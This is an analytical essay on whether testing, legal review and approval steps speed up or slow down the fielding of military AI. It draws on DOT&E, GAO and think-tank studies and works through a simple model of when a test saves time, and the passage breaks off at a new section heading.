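# Does safety work speed up or slow down the fielding of military AI?

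## The claim, its opponents and how speed is measured

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons and drones, targeting, intelligence analysis, and command and control. It is usually a component, such as the software that picks out vehicles in a drone's video, rather than a standalone product. Safety work is what people do before a unit receives the system to make sure it behaves as intended and within the law. Engineers and soldiers test it, lawyers review it, security officials decide whether it may run on government networks, designers build in limits on what it can do, and instructors train the operators. Fielding is the delivery of the system to the units that will use it. Officials and researchers disagree about whether safety work speeds up or slows down fielding.

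Safety work can reasonably be expected to delay fielding, because it can add steps to a procurement process that is already slow. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, note that the F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s until 2011 to go from concept to first deliveries. Procurement must also fulfil a state's legal obligations and policy commitments, they write, and the steps that protect those commitments can slow delivery. Goussac and Boulanin doubt that the choice between speed and care is as stark as it may then seem to governments, because a supplier who knows from the start what the military will require can design for it and avoid an expensive retrofit.

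Kathleen Hicks, deputy defense secretary under President Biden, rejected the choice between speed and safety. "We don't have the luxury of choosing one or the other," she told technology and defence industry officials on 21 February 2024, saying the Pentagon needed "speed and safety", according to the trade publication Inside Defense. Needing both does not make them compatible. She came closer to giving a reason when she said that AI is useful only where it is both trusted and trustworthy, as reported on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base. If that is right, skipping the work that earns trust saves no time, because the system will sit unused.

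Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a related argument in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (March 2026). He agreed that the Pentagon must adopt AI faster, but called it "a fallacy" to blame policies or "hand-wringing about ethics" for the slow pace. He blamed rigid bureaucracies, slow acquisition and military cultures that resist change. He argued that militaries want rules for AI because they want their weapons to work. He cited as a warning the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and which US forces then effectively took offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

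These statements support a weaker claim, that safety work adds little delay compared with everything else that holds a programme up, and a stronger one, that it leads to earlier fielding because systems that skip it fail, get withdrawn or go unused. Scharre argues for the weaker claim in his "fallacy" passage, and the Patriot story suggests the stronger. His version of the weaker claim is also imprecise, because an office that takes a year to certify software is part of the bureaucracy and is also doing safety work. Whether "policy" or "bureaucracy" caused the delay therefore depends partly on how one classifies that office.

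The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, took the opposing view in the AI strategy it adopted in January: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its makers and users intend. On this view, haste is risky but the risk is worth taking, which makes sense only if taking it speeds up fielding. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Hicks's remark about trust is a reason to doubt it. Critics of slow approval can point to Ukraine, which cut its approval time for drones to weeks.

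### From prototype to unit

A system must pass a set of tests and approvals, called qualification, before a unit may receive it. The steps overlap, and which ones apply depends on the type of system.

In developmental testing, the manufacturer and the programme office try to find out what the system can do and where it fails while the design is still changing. Operational testing comes later, and US law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. For major weapons, the Pentagon's operational test office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges the results. The office is independent of the programmes that buy the weapons.

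Operational tests can find problems that developmental tests miss. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a set of case studies of late programmes, describes a radio terminal that appeared to function properly at the end of developmental testing. In the operational test, aboard F/A-18 fighters, it ran 8.1 hours between failures, against a requirement of more than 25. One of the two manufacturers had changed its hardware between the tests, and the developmental tests had not covered every mission.

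Anything that flies also needs airworthiness certification. Specialists in the relevant service certify that a particular configuration of the aircraft, including its software, can fly safely within stated limits. They must reassess it whenever the configuration changes. For a missile-warning and jamming system on Marine Corps helicopters, DOT&E reported that implementing a software fix and getting flight clearance for it took an average of six to eight weeks per update. At that rate, a programme that handled updates one at a time would complete six to nine a year.

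Software needs an authority to operate before it can run on government networks. An official reviews the evidence on its security and signs the authorization if the remaining risk is acceptable. For an AI tool that isn't part of an aircraft or weapon, such as a program that sorts intelligence reports, this may well be the main approval needed before fielding.

Weapons go through a legal review too. Military lawyers ask whether the weapon would break the law of war in its normal and expected use, for instance because nobody can aim it accurately at a military target. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to carry out these reviews. The United States never joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires the review.

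Autonomous weapons face one more step. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as well as some that are only partly autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out what the 2023 version requires. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows weapons that no human steers, as long as people decide how, when, where and why to use them. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended; if it can't, it must break off or get instructions from the operator. If the system's operating state changes, for example because it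 has kept learning, it must be tested again. That last rule would seldom matter for a conventional missile, but it could make testing a continuing process for software that learns.

There is also the senior review, which DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, described in 2023 as "something more" than the testing and oversight that every weapon gets. The review happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

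The review required by Directive 3000.09 covers fewer systems than its reputation suggests. The directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, such as software that analyses intelligence. Among the remaining weapons, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several defensive kinds that need no senior review, including operator-supervised systems that shoot down incoming attacks on a base, and systems that defend ships or vehicles with people on board. Because the directive does not apply to most military AI, it is a poor explanation for the slow arrival of military AI in general.

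The directive is now part of the dispute. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, so that it keeps pace with AI. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding by shortening tests or reducing human judgment.

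### Three meanings of speed

People who argue about whether a system was fielded quickly often have different dates in mind. One is first use, when a unit takes the system into operations, perhaps with only a handful of prototypes. Another is formal approval. For large American programmes, the most important approval is usually the full-rate production decision, the decision to build the weapon in quantity. A third is effective use at scale, when many units have the system, know how to operate it and get the performance they need from it while an enemy tries to disrupt it.

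The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone that a crew flies by remote control, shows how far apart these dates can be. The May 2008 schedule placed the full-rate production decision after the first operational test. DOT&E reports that the Reaper did not meet all of its key requirements in that test, and the decision was not made as planned. The Air Force redesigned the aircraft. Meanwhile, urgent requests from the field and changes ordered by the Air Force and the Pentagon kept altering its hardware and software. The programme also created problems for itself, such as leaving necessary construction money out of its budget and having no integrated master schedule. DOT&E put the delay in the production decision at more than seven years.

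Deliveries of the aircraft were unaffected. The Air Force had bought a new batch nearly every year since fiscal year 2004, because it needed the drones to fly the number of combat patrols it had been ordered to keep in the air. American programmes may buy limited quantities before the full-rate decision, and in this case those purchases made up almost the whole fleet. The Air Force eventually replaced the decision with a lesser review, because it would already have bought nearly every aircraft it wanted by the time the next operational test was over.

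The Reaper was seven years late if speed is measured by formal approval, but it had no significant delay if speed is measured by first use. Effective use is harder to date because crews flew the drone over battlefields throughout that period, but in a version that fell short of its requirements. The version meant to meet them came later. A study that records a seven-year delay is accurate about formal approval but gives very little information about how long anyone waited for a drone.

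Deliveries can also make a program look on time when what it delivers doesn't meet requirements. The Air Force bought the C-130J transport as a commercial item, without the usual decision points, and accepted aircraft early. Its testers halted one phase of operational testing in 2000 and judged the aircraft neither effective nor suitable. In 2004 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the first 50 aircraft did not meet the contract specifications or the operational requirements.

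DOT&E's table of delays uses different milestones for different programmes. For one it gives the delay to the full-rate production decision, for another the delay to initial operational capability (the point at which a first unit can use the system), and for a third the late launch of a satellite. An average of these delays would therefore not mean much.

What gets blamed for a delay also depends on which date is used to measure speed. Suppose a test shows that a drone loses its way when the enemy jams it, and the repair takes six months. If speed is measured by the date of first use, the test and repair caused the delay, because the unit could have had the drone, fault included, six months earlier. If it is measured by the date of effective use, the fault caused the delay and the test only revealed it. Much of the disagreement between advocates and critics of testing seems to come from using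 different dates, with both sides describing the same events correctly.

### Why the evidence is weak in kind

A randomized test of the claim would assign heavy safety work to half of a group of similar systems and compare the dates on which units could use them effectively. No armed force does this, so the evidence is historical, and historically the risky and difficult systems get the most testing. Directive 3000.09, for example, reserves its extra review for weapons that choose their own targets, which are probably also among the hardest to build well. If they arrive late, the cause could be the review, the engineering or both. Waivers also distort the comparison. An urgently needed system may skip some of the review, but it also tends to get money and the attention of senior people, so light review will look faster than it is. Both effects bias a simple comparison against safety work.

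The largest collection of cases has a different flaw: it includes only late programmes. DOT&E studied 115 of the 320 programmes on its oversight list in April 2014, chosen because they were at least six months late and had a full-rate decision date after 2000. These cases can show why those programmes were late, but not how often a programme went through equally thorough testing and arrived on time, or whether programmes with less testing did any better.

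Some of the most relevant material is secret. DOT&E left out a small number of programmes because their case studies would have been classified. It included one air-to-air missile but could report only that "multiple classified missile problems" had delayed it. Goussac and Boulanin drew on policy documents, a closed workshop and interviews with procurement officials, but still found it difficult to establish how states carry out their commitments on responsible military AI when they speed up their buying. Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver under the directive, but this helps its defence committees more than it helps outside researchers.

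Cases that involve AI are scarcer still, since most of the record concerns aircraft, missiles, radios and ships. Even the senior review, the one step that the Pentagon designed for autonomous weapons, may hardly ever have been used. After the 2023 revision, the trade publication Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that implied no system had ever had to undergo the review, either because no proposed weapon had met the criteria or because those that did had received waivers. Other Pentagon statements from the same period were more ambiguous. If no weapon has gone through the review, it cannot have delayed one directly, though it may have discouraged some programme managers from proposing one.

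Nearly everyone who has written on the subject has a stake in it. DOT&E exists to test weapons, and it concluded that testing "per se" does not cause delay. Hicks signed the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and Scharre led the working group that drafted the original. The Pentagon's present leaders have promised speed, and companies that sell AI to armed forces gain from shorter approvals; Goussac and Boulanin list industry advocacy among the pressures for faster purchasing. These stakes don't make any of them wrong, but admissions that go against a source's own interest deserve extra weight, and DOT&E's case studies contain several. In one, the Navy missed planned tests of a system for sharing radar data because it had failed to get the civil aviation authority's permission to switch on the aircraft's sensors.

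## When a test saves time: the arithmetic

The record is too patchy for a clean comparison, so this section uses a small model to work out what would have to be true for a test to speed up fielding. The model is only an illustration, and its round numbers do not describe any real programme. It measures speed by the date on which a unit has a system that works, rather than the date of first use, because a test that delays delivery always delays first use.

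Suppose a system is ready to hand over today. It has a serious fault with probability p, and a unit that receives a faulty one can't use it until somebody repairs it. The repair takes r months before fielding and R months after. R is usually larger, because the unit first has to notice the fault, and engineers then have to recall or modify equipment already spread over several bases. A test delays fielding by q months and catches the fault, if there is one, with probability c. The delay may be shorter than the test itself, and can be zero if the test runs while the factory is still tooling up.

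### The inequality

Without the test, the unit has a working system at once if there is no fault, and after R months if there is. The average wait is

p × R

With the test, the unit always waits q months. If the test catches a fault, which happens with probability p × c, the repair adds r months. If the system has a fault and the test misses it, which happens with probability p × (1 − c), the unit receives a faulty system and waits R months more. The average wait is

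q + p × c × r + p × (1 − c) × R

Subtracting this from p × R gives the average time that the test saves:

p × c × (R − r) − q

Testing therefore brings a working system sooner only if

**q < p × c × (R − r)**

Here p × c is the chance that the test finds a fault, and R − r is the time saved by finding it early. A step that cannot find faults, such as a six-month wait for a signature, has a c of zero and delays fielding by its full length.

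Suppose a system is slow to repair, such as an aircraft whose faulty wiring has to be removed from every airframe, and p is 0.5, c is 0.8, r is 3 months and R is 24 months. Early repair saves an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × (24 − 3) = 8.4 months, so a six-month test saves 2.4 months overall. The average wait falls from 12 months to 9.6.

That average combines very different outcomes. Half of the time, the system has no fault and the test delays it six months without any benefit. In another 40 percent of cases, the test finds the fault and the unit has a working system after nine months instead of 24. In the remaining 10 percent, the test misses the fault and the wait grows from 24 months to 30. So a manager whose system passes can truthfully say that testing delayed it by six months, even though testing was the right decision given the odds. A commander may care less about the average saving of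 2.4 months than about the chance of waiting two years or longer, which drops from one in two to one in ten.

For a cheap drone whose maker can send out a software fix or a new batch within weeks, r might be half a month and R one month. With p and c unchanged, early repair saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 months, or about six days. A six-month test then loses a net 5.8 months, and even a two-week test loses 0.3. If every drone had a fault and the test caught every one, early repair would still save only half a month.

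### Who sets p, and who acts on the result

Analysts have valued weapon tests in a similar way since at least the 1960s. *An Adaptive Method of Test Selection in System Development* (Hakansson 1967), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defined the value of a test as the amount by which it lowers the expected cost of reaching a working system. Its example is a missile with guidance and propulsion subsystems. When each subsystem had a 50 percent chance of working, the cheapest plan was to run all three available tests, and testing nothing was the worst. When each had a 95 percent chance, a single centrifuge test of the guidance was best, and testing nothing came second.

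The inequality behaves in the same way. If p for the costly system falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the expected saving falls from 8.4 months to 0.84, and a six-month test takes longer than it is likely to save. Developers have to estimate p because, as Hakansson pointed out, they have no directly applicable experience to go on. Some disputes about whether a test is worth the wait are probably disagreements about p between a programme office that believes in its design and testers who have seen other designs fail.

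His example also includes false alarms, which the inequality leaves out. One of his guidance tests fails a working subsystem 10 percent of the time. If the costly system's test had the same false-alarm rate, and each false alarm took as long as a real repair, the average wait would grow by 0.15 months. False alarms add more delay when p is low, because more of the systems tested are sound, or when engineers spend a long time looking for a fault that isn't there.

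A test also has to be able to change what happens next. *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory* (Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed, 2024), which DOT&E funded, gives the example of a system that costs $400 million to build and is equally likely to be good, and worth $1 billion, or bad, and worth nothing. Building it untested is worth $100 million on average. A $20 million test that shows for certain whether the system is good raises that to $280 million, because the buyer then builds it only if it is good. If the buyer had already decided to accept the system whatever the result, the paper's method would typically recommend stopping the test at once. In the inequality, a fault that nobody will repair before fielding therefore counts the same as a fault the test missed.

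The gain in Ferry and colleagues' example comes from the option to reject the system, which the inequality leaves out. The example does not include a cost for delay, but one is easy to add. Testing remains the better choice unless the delay reduces the value of a good system by more than $360 million. That is a wide margin for a system with a long life, but it may not be for one that an enemy can soon counter.

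### Whether late repair really takes longer

The case for testing as a way to save time depends on R being much larger than r. Engineers have long treated this as common sense, and for complex hardware there is evidence that late repair at least costs more. NASA's Stecklein set the cost of fixing a requirements error at 1 unit if engineers find it while still writing the requirements. The cost rose to 3 to 8 units during design, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 during operation. These figures measure cost rather than time, so they can't be used directly in the inequality, but a repair that costs hundreds of times more is unlikely to be quick.

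Software may be an exception to the rule that errors take longer to fix the later they are found. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for this effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and did not find it. The median coding error took 10 minutes to fix in code review and 16 in acceptance testing. The median requirements error took 13 minutes in the first review and 24 in system testing. Fix times varied so much that nearly all of these differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also traced almost every citation for the rule to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm and his related work.

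If R were equal to r, no test could save any time. But Menzies and colleagues only studied fixes made up to acceptance testing, before the customer has the product, so they did not measure R as it is used here. Their median project lasted 61 days and produced about 4,200 lines of code. They also counted only working time, whereas a unit's wait is measured in calendar time. The Marine Corps helicopters waited weeks for each software fix and its flight clearance, even if the programming took only minutes.

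Flight clearance is safety work, so the approval system helps set R. If an office took a year to clear each update, long tests before fielding would seem wise, because any fault they missed would stay in service for at least a year. If the same office cleared updates in a week, some of those tests would take more time than they saved. Long tests and slow updates thus justify each other, and a reformer who shortens only the tests could end up with faulty systems that nobody can repair quickly.

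Commercial software firms face the same choice. *Sell First, Fix Later*, an economic model of when to release a program, finds that a firm can enter the market earlier if it invests more in its ability to issue patches. One patch can repair every copy, so a vendor with many customers has a reason to release a buggier product and fix it later. Military AI usually combines software and hardware. In principle, a developer can replace vehicle-recognition software overnight, but cannot replace the camera that supplies its images as quickly.

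### An enemy who adapts

So far we have counted a month's wait as only a month lost. In a war the loss can be greater, because the enemy is working on a way to defeat the system. The countermeasure cycle, L, is the time an enemy needs to make a new system much less effective, for example by jamming it. If the enemy has already started when the test begins, a test of q months uses up a share q/L of the system's useful life. If L is four months, a two-week test uses up one eighth of that life and a six-month test uses up all of it. For an aircraft that stays useful for 20 years, a six-month test uses up 2.5 percent.

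Waiting to field a weapon shortens the useful life of some systems but not others. An enemy who has never met a new weapon can't start to counter it, so the wait uses up none of its life. But many systems are designed for a particular threat, such as a drone built to fly on frequencies that the enemy doesn't yet jam, and the enemy will change what it jams whether or not the drone has arrived. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, describes a slower version of this problem in large programmes. Planners set requirements from what they know and expect of the enemy, but the final operational assessment sometimes comes years later. By then the system may meet its requirements and still be unsuited to the fighting.

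The cheap drone has four months of useful life. Untested, it loses an average of half a month to faults and gives 3.5 months of service. A two-week test reduces average service to 3.2 months.

The result changes if the fault is in a part that nobody can replace at the front. R is then longer than L, so a faulty drone that reaches the unit is never useful. Without a test, half the drones work for four months and half never work, for an average of two months of service. With a two-week test, half work for 3.5 months, another 40 percent work for three months after a two-week repair, and the rest provide no service, for an average of 2.95 months. A short countermeasure cycle therefore rules out long tests, but it can make a short test more valuable because there may be no time for a second attempt.

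### The first month and the last

The inequality treats a test as a single block that a programme either runs or skips. In practice someone also decides how long it lasts, and c grows with time. It usually grows fastest at the start, because the common and obvious faults turn up first. An extra month is worth having only if it raises c by more than 1 ÷ (p × (R − r)). For the costly system that is 1 ÷ 10.5, or about 9.5 percentage points. Suppose its six-month test finds faults at this rate:

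| Month of testing | Share of faults caught so far | Months saved by that month's finds | Net gain so far, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 78% | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Compared with no test, the whole test still saves 2.4 months, but its last three months add a net delay of about two. The testing therefore sped up this programme, even though it went on too long. DOT&E's 2011 briefing *Testing Doesn't Cost*, whose full title adds "It Pays", makes a claim about the total effect of testing. Even if that claim is correct, it can't settle whether a particular programme should have stopped testing earlier.

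Boehm (2004), in *Automating Value-Based Software Engineering (VBSE)*, drew the same kind of curve for commercial software, using estimates from cost and quality models. Adding 12 percent to test time cut the relative chance of a defect-related loss from 1.0 to 0.475. Going from 34 percent extra to 54 percent cut it only from 0.125 to 0.06, while the expected loss from reaching the market late rose from 0.30 to 1.0. For an ordinary business, the combined risk is lowest at 22 percent extra. For a financial firm, where Boehm made defects three times as costly, 22 percent is still the best of his five options, though 34 percent is nearly as good. In his numbers, higher stakes justify only slightly more testing, because by then few defects are left to find and the expected loss from delay is rising steeply.

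Rules can push testing past this point. In *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, Ferry (2023) compared ways of deciding when to stop testing a weapon that either hits or misses. When he made each trial ten times as expensive, testers who valued the weapon by how useful it would be stopped much sooner. Testers who had to show with 95 percent confidence that it hit at least 80 percent of the time barely changed their behaviour. They gave the weapon full value if it just met that standard and none if it just missed, so they kept running trials in the hope of meeting it.

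The table assumes that every month brings more of the same kind of test, so it doesn't show that the last month is always the one to cut. If ordinary users first take the system into realistic conditions in the final month, that month may reveal faults that earlier testing would not have found, however long it ran, as happened with the radio terminal that began failing aboard F/A-18s. *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001) argues that many cheap tests may be the better use of money where tests find problems independently of one another, and a few realistic tests where each test refines the one before. In a simple form of the paper's model, the best number of tests is the square root of the avoidable cost divided by the cost of one test, so if the cost of a test falls to a quarter, it is worth running twice as many.

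### What a count of months leaves out

A faulty system is often useful before it is repaired, but the inequality assumes it is worthless until then. The Reaper flew combat patrols for years while falling short of its requirements, and the units on the ground would hardly have preferred to go without it. Suppose the system that takes two years to repair is half as useful during that time as a working one. The unit then loses the equivalent of 12 months of use rather than 24. Early repair now saves 0.4 × (12 − 3) = 3.6 months, so the six-month test that gained 2.4 months loses 2.4 instead. The test stops saving time once the faulty system is more than a quarter as useful as a working one.

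A fault can also make a system worse than nothing, as when the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft. If the faulty version does half as much harm as a working one does good, two years with it count as 36 months lost, and the same test gains 7.2 months. So the answer depends heavily on what kind of fault the testers expect. A drone with a shorter range than promised is still useful, but it may be better not to field one that sometimes attacks its own side.

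A month's delay does little harm in peacetime, but during an offensive soldiers can die because they had to fight without the system. Hakansson expected the cost of time to rise steadily in most projects and sharply in a crash programme, but he set it to zero to keep his model simple.

Researchers have tried to count such losses for self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's finding that introducing the cars once they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This supports critics of slow approval up to a point, but somebody still has to test whether the cars meet the lower standard. The case for early release is also weaker in war, because an enemy, unlike other drivers, studies software for weaknesses.

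Harm to civilians is the hardest kind of harm to count in months. We can assign friendly losses a value and add it to the sum, as in the Patriot example, but the law of war does not treat harm to civilians that way. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a military target is unlawful no matter how many months fielding it early would save, so the length of the test does not matter for faults of that kind.

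## What US weapons programmes show about testing and delay

DOT&E has reviewed the records of late US weapons programmes three times to find out what delayed them. Its largest study, from 2014, covered 115 cases, with delays ranging from six months to 15 years for an upgrade to the Patriot. Most of the programmes were late for more than one reason.

DOT&E found that faults discovered in testing contributed to the delay in 87 of the 115 cases. Developmental tests alone revealed the faults in 38 of these cases, operational tests alone in 17, and both in 32. Funding, scheduling or management problems contributed in 72 cases, and manufacturing, software development or integration problems in 61. Problems in running a test, such as bad instruments or a missing target, contributed in 26, and every one of those programmes also had another cause of delay. J. Michael Gilmore, then the office's director,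 stated his conclusion, "Fixing, not testing, delays programs", in a heading of DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report*.

According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, two problems in new software for the Sidewinder air-to-air missile halted the software's operational test for 11 months. One was a calculation that came close to dividing by zero, which made the missile swerve wildly after launch and endangered the F-16 that had fired it. Engineers fixed both problems before units received the software.

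Finding a fault does not help if nobody acts on it. The Army's Stryker reconnaissance vehicle, which detects nuclear, biological and chemical contamination, broke down too often in developmental testing. The programme went on to the operational test anyway, where more breakdowns kept crews from doing their mission. The decision to build it in quantity slipped by more than four years.

The Pentagon had reached a similar conclusion in 2011, after programme managers complained that testers were adding requirements beyond the scope of their programmes. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reports that a team led by Kathleen Paige, a retired rear admiral, investigated the complaint and found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or time. The Office of the Secretary of Defense combined this finding with DOT&E's own review of 40 late programmes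 in a memorandum, *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). Gilmore signed it with Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, so the conclusion had support from outside the testing community. Later that year, Gilmore's *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* extended the review to 67 programmes, two of which were over budget but not late.

| Review | Programmes | Faults found in testing contributed | Problems in running the test contributed | Running the test was the only cause |
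|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 40 | 37 (93%) | 7 (18%) | 0 |
| December 2011 | 67 | 56 (84%) | 8 (12%) | 1 |
| August 2014 | 115 | 87 (76%) | 26 (23%) | 0 |

The single exception was an Army battlefield command system called FBCB2. Its operational test waited a year because the unit assigned to run it had deployed. In 2014 DOT&E listed a second cause of delay for the system, so the finding that testing was never the sole cause depends partly on how analysts sorted the causes.

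The 2014 figures also give a rough minimum for p × c, the chance that a test finds a serious fault. In at least 87 of the 320 programmes on DOT&E's list (27 percent), testing found a fault that contributed to a delay of six months or more. If repairs took three months before fielding and 24 months after, as in the example of the costly system, testing would justify a delay of up to 5.7 months at a 27 percent chance of finding a serious fault. But nobody knows how long these repairs would have taken if the faults had first appeared in service.

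### What the counts cannot settle

DOT&E measured delay against a programme's published schedule, so testing that took as long as planned did not count as delay. Suppose a programme plans to take ten years, including two for testing, but takes eleven because a test reveals a fault that needs a year of redesign. DOT&E would record a one-year delay and attribute it to the fault, even if six months of testing would have been enough. The studies are good evidence that tests seldom overrun by enough to delay a programme on their own, but they can't show whether the planned tests were too long. The 2014 study also covers only late programmes, so it offers no comparison with any that skipped tests without later problems.

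Some of the faults were failures to meet requirements that the military later relaxed. The Navy wanted its Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned vehicle that tows a mine-detecting sensor, to run for 150 hours between serious failures. It ran for an estimated 20 to 45. In 2010 the Pentagon restructured the programme and lowered the requirement to 75 hours for the vehicle alone. The vehicle still fell far short of that, so the testers had found a real weakness. But a vehicle that ran for 100 hours would have failed the original requirement and passed the new one, and its delay would have counted as a performance problem under DOT&E's categories.

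Gilmore also went beyond his statistics when he wrote that performance problems found in testing significantly affected the length of delays. A footnote in DOT&E's annual report gives a p-value of 0.11 for problems found in operational tests and more than 0.30 for those found in developmental tests, and DOT&E treated only values below 0.10 as significant. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were none. Problems in running tests also had a p-value above 0.30. Manufacturing, software and integration problems had the clearest link to longer delays, with a p-value of 0.001.

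Almost none of the 115 systems used machine learning, and repairs to learned software may be more likely to cause new faults. An engineer who replaces a bad connector in a missile is unlikely to make its guidance worse. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former Army aviation officer, describes a "seesaw effect" in which fixing one problem creates others. When developers trained self-driving cars on data from crashes, the cars learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more. If military AI behaves the same way, each repair will need a new round of tests, which would make faults slower to fix both before and after fielding. The older record therefore doesn't tell us how much time early testing of military AI would save.

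### Waiting for ships, targets and ranges

Problems in running tests contributed to delays in 16 of the Navy's 43 programmes, compared with 10 of the 72 others. Many of the Navy programmes had to wait for a ship, a target or the system to be tested. Others had trouble with instruments or test procedures. The LPD 17, an amphibious ship, lacked targets and Marines for its tests.

The Air Force had a similar difficulty with MALD, a small decoy that flies ahead of aircraft to confuse air defences. Only one Pentagon range could reproduce the electronic warfare that the test required, and other users needed it too. The range was also short of qualified staff, so the data took more than two months to analyse and distribute. The operational test started more than three years late, partly for these reasons and partly because the decoy had failed early tests. The test revealed two faults that, according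 to DOT&E, would otherwise have stayed hidden until the first day of combat.

Critics of testing are right that programmes lost time here, but a shorter test would have been a poor way to reduce MALD's delay. A second range, or more staff at the first, might have saved time and still found the two faults. The total time that extra capacity would have saved is harder to estimate, because every programme in the 2014 study that had a problem running tests also had another cause of delay. A programme waiting for a redesigned part, for example, loses no time if the target ship is unavailable in the meantime.

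### The disputes that GAO examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had less of a stake in the answer than DOT&E. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked officials in the armed services which programmes had serious disputes with DOT&E. The officials named 42 of the 454 programmes that DOT&E had overseen in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO examined ten of the most serious cases and concluded that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all ten. In seven, settling the dispute had only a limited effect on cost and schedule.

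The other three were expensive. DOT&E wanted the Navy to test a new destroyer's defences on an unmanned ship, because firing realistic missiles at a crewed ship is too dangerous. This would cost an estimated $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy could perhaps recover $230 million by reusing the equipment. For the F-35, DOT&E asked for better equipment to imitate enemy air defences. The Pentagon provided about $491 million for this equipment, which would also help it test other aircraft.

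The third dispute was about when to test the Navy's new aircraft carrier, the Gerald R. Ford. DOT&E wanted the Navy to set off an explosive charge underwater near the ship before its first deployment. The Navy estimated that this could delay the deployment by one to six months, and it may well have been right. The Navy first proposed to do the test on the next carrier instead, five to seven years later, and then on the Ford after its first deployment. Waiting for the next carrier would have meant finding any weakness years later, when the Navy would have had less chance to correct it in ships still under construction.

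A smaller case, a stronger combat helmet that the Marine Corps needed urgently, is closer to what critics of testing have in mind. DOT&E introduced a standard helmet test shortly before the first helmet was due. The helmet failed, partly because of the test methods. It passed a second test in 2011, but then a manufacturing change weakened it and it failed again. Officials reported a delay of about 12 months and partly blamed DOT&E's rules. DOT&E attributed most of the delay to extra tests that the programme ran after the first failure and to the manufacturer's production problems. Both explanations seem partly right. The Marine Corps had also hoped to speed up delivery by mixing sizes in each batch, but neither it nor DOT&E found a workable way to check the quality of mixed batches. The manufacturer therefore used single-size batches, as is usual in industry. This reduced the risk of issuing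 bad helmets, but units had to wait until every size was ready.

Testers sometimes argued for less demanding requirements. The Air Force wanted a new long-range radar to run for 720 hours between critical failures. DOT&E objected that nobody had justified the figure and that the radar would probably not reach it. The objection delayed the request for bids, and the Air Force then lowered the requirement to 495 hours. Officials on both sides expected the programme to benefit. Safety work costs least at this stage because nothing has been built that would need repair.

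GAO warned that its ten cases do not represent all programmes. Its method also misses programme offices that accept a long test without arguing. Service officials complained about how long DOT&E took to approve test plans, and said its senior staff sometimes rejected plans that its junior staff had agreed to. In later slides on the same work, GAO added that programmes spend considerable time on milestone documents that many acquisition officials do not value highly.

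Some of the friction is about money. According to Gilmore, operational testing added an average of 0.65 percent to total acquisition costs across 78 programmes. Steckler cites a RAND report that puts testing much higher, at 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. The figures are compatible because Gilmore counted only operational testing and divided by a total that includes production. But a programme has to pay for most of its operational testing near the end of development, when it has little money left.

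Small programmes can also spend a larger share of their budgets on testing. Operational testing took 4.1 percent of the cost of an $8.3 million aircrew helmet programme and 5.1 percent of the cost of an $87 million missile upgrade, according to DOT&E. This matters for cheap drones because a realistic test needs a range, instruments and an opposing force, whatever the drone costs.

### Systems built in a hurry

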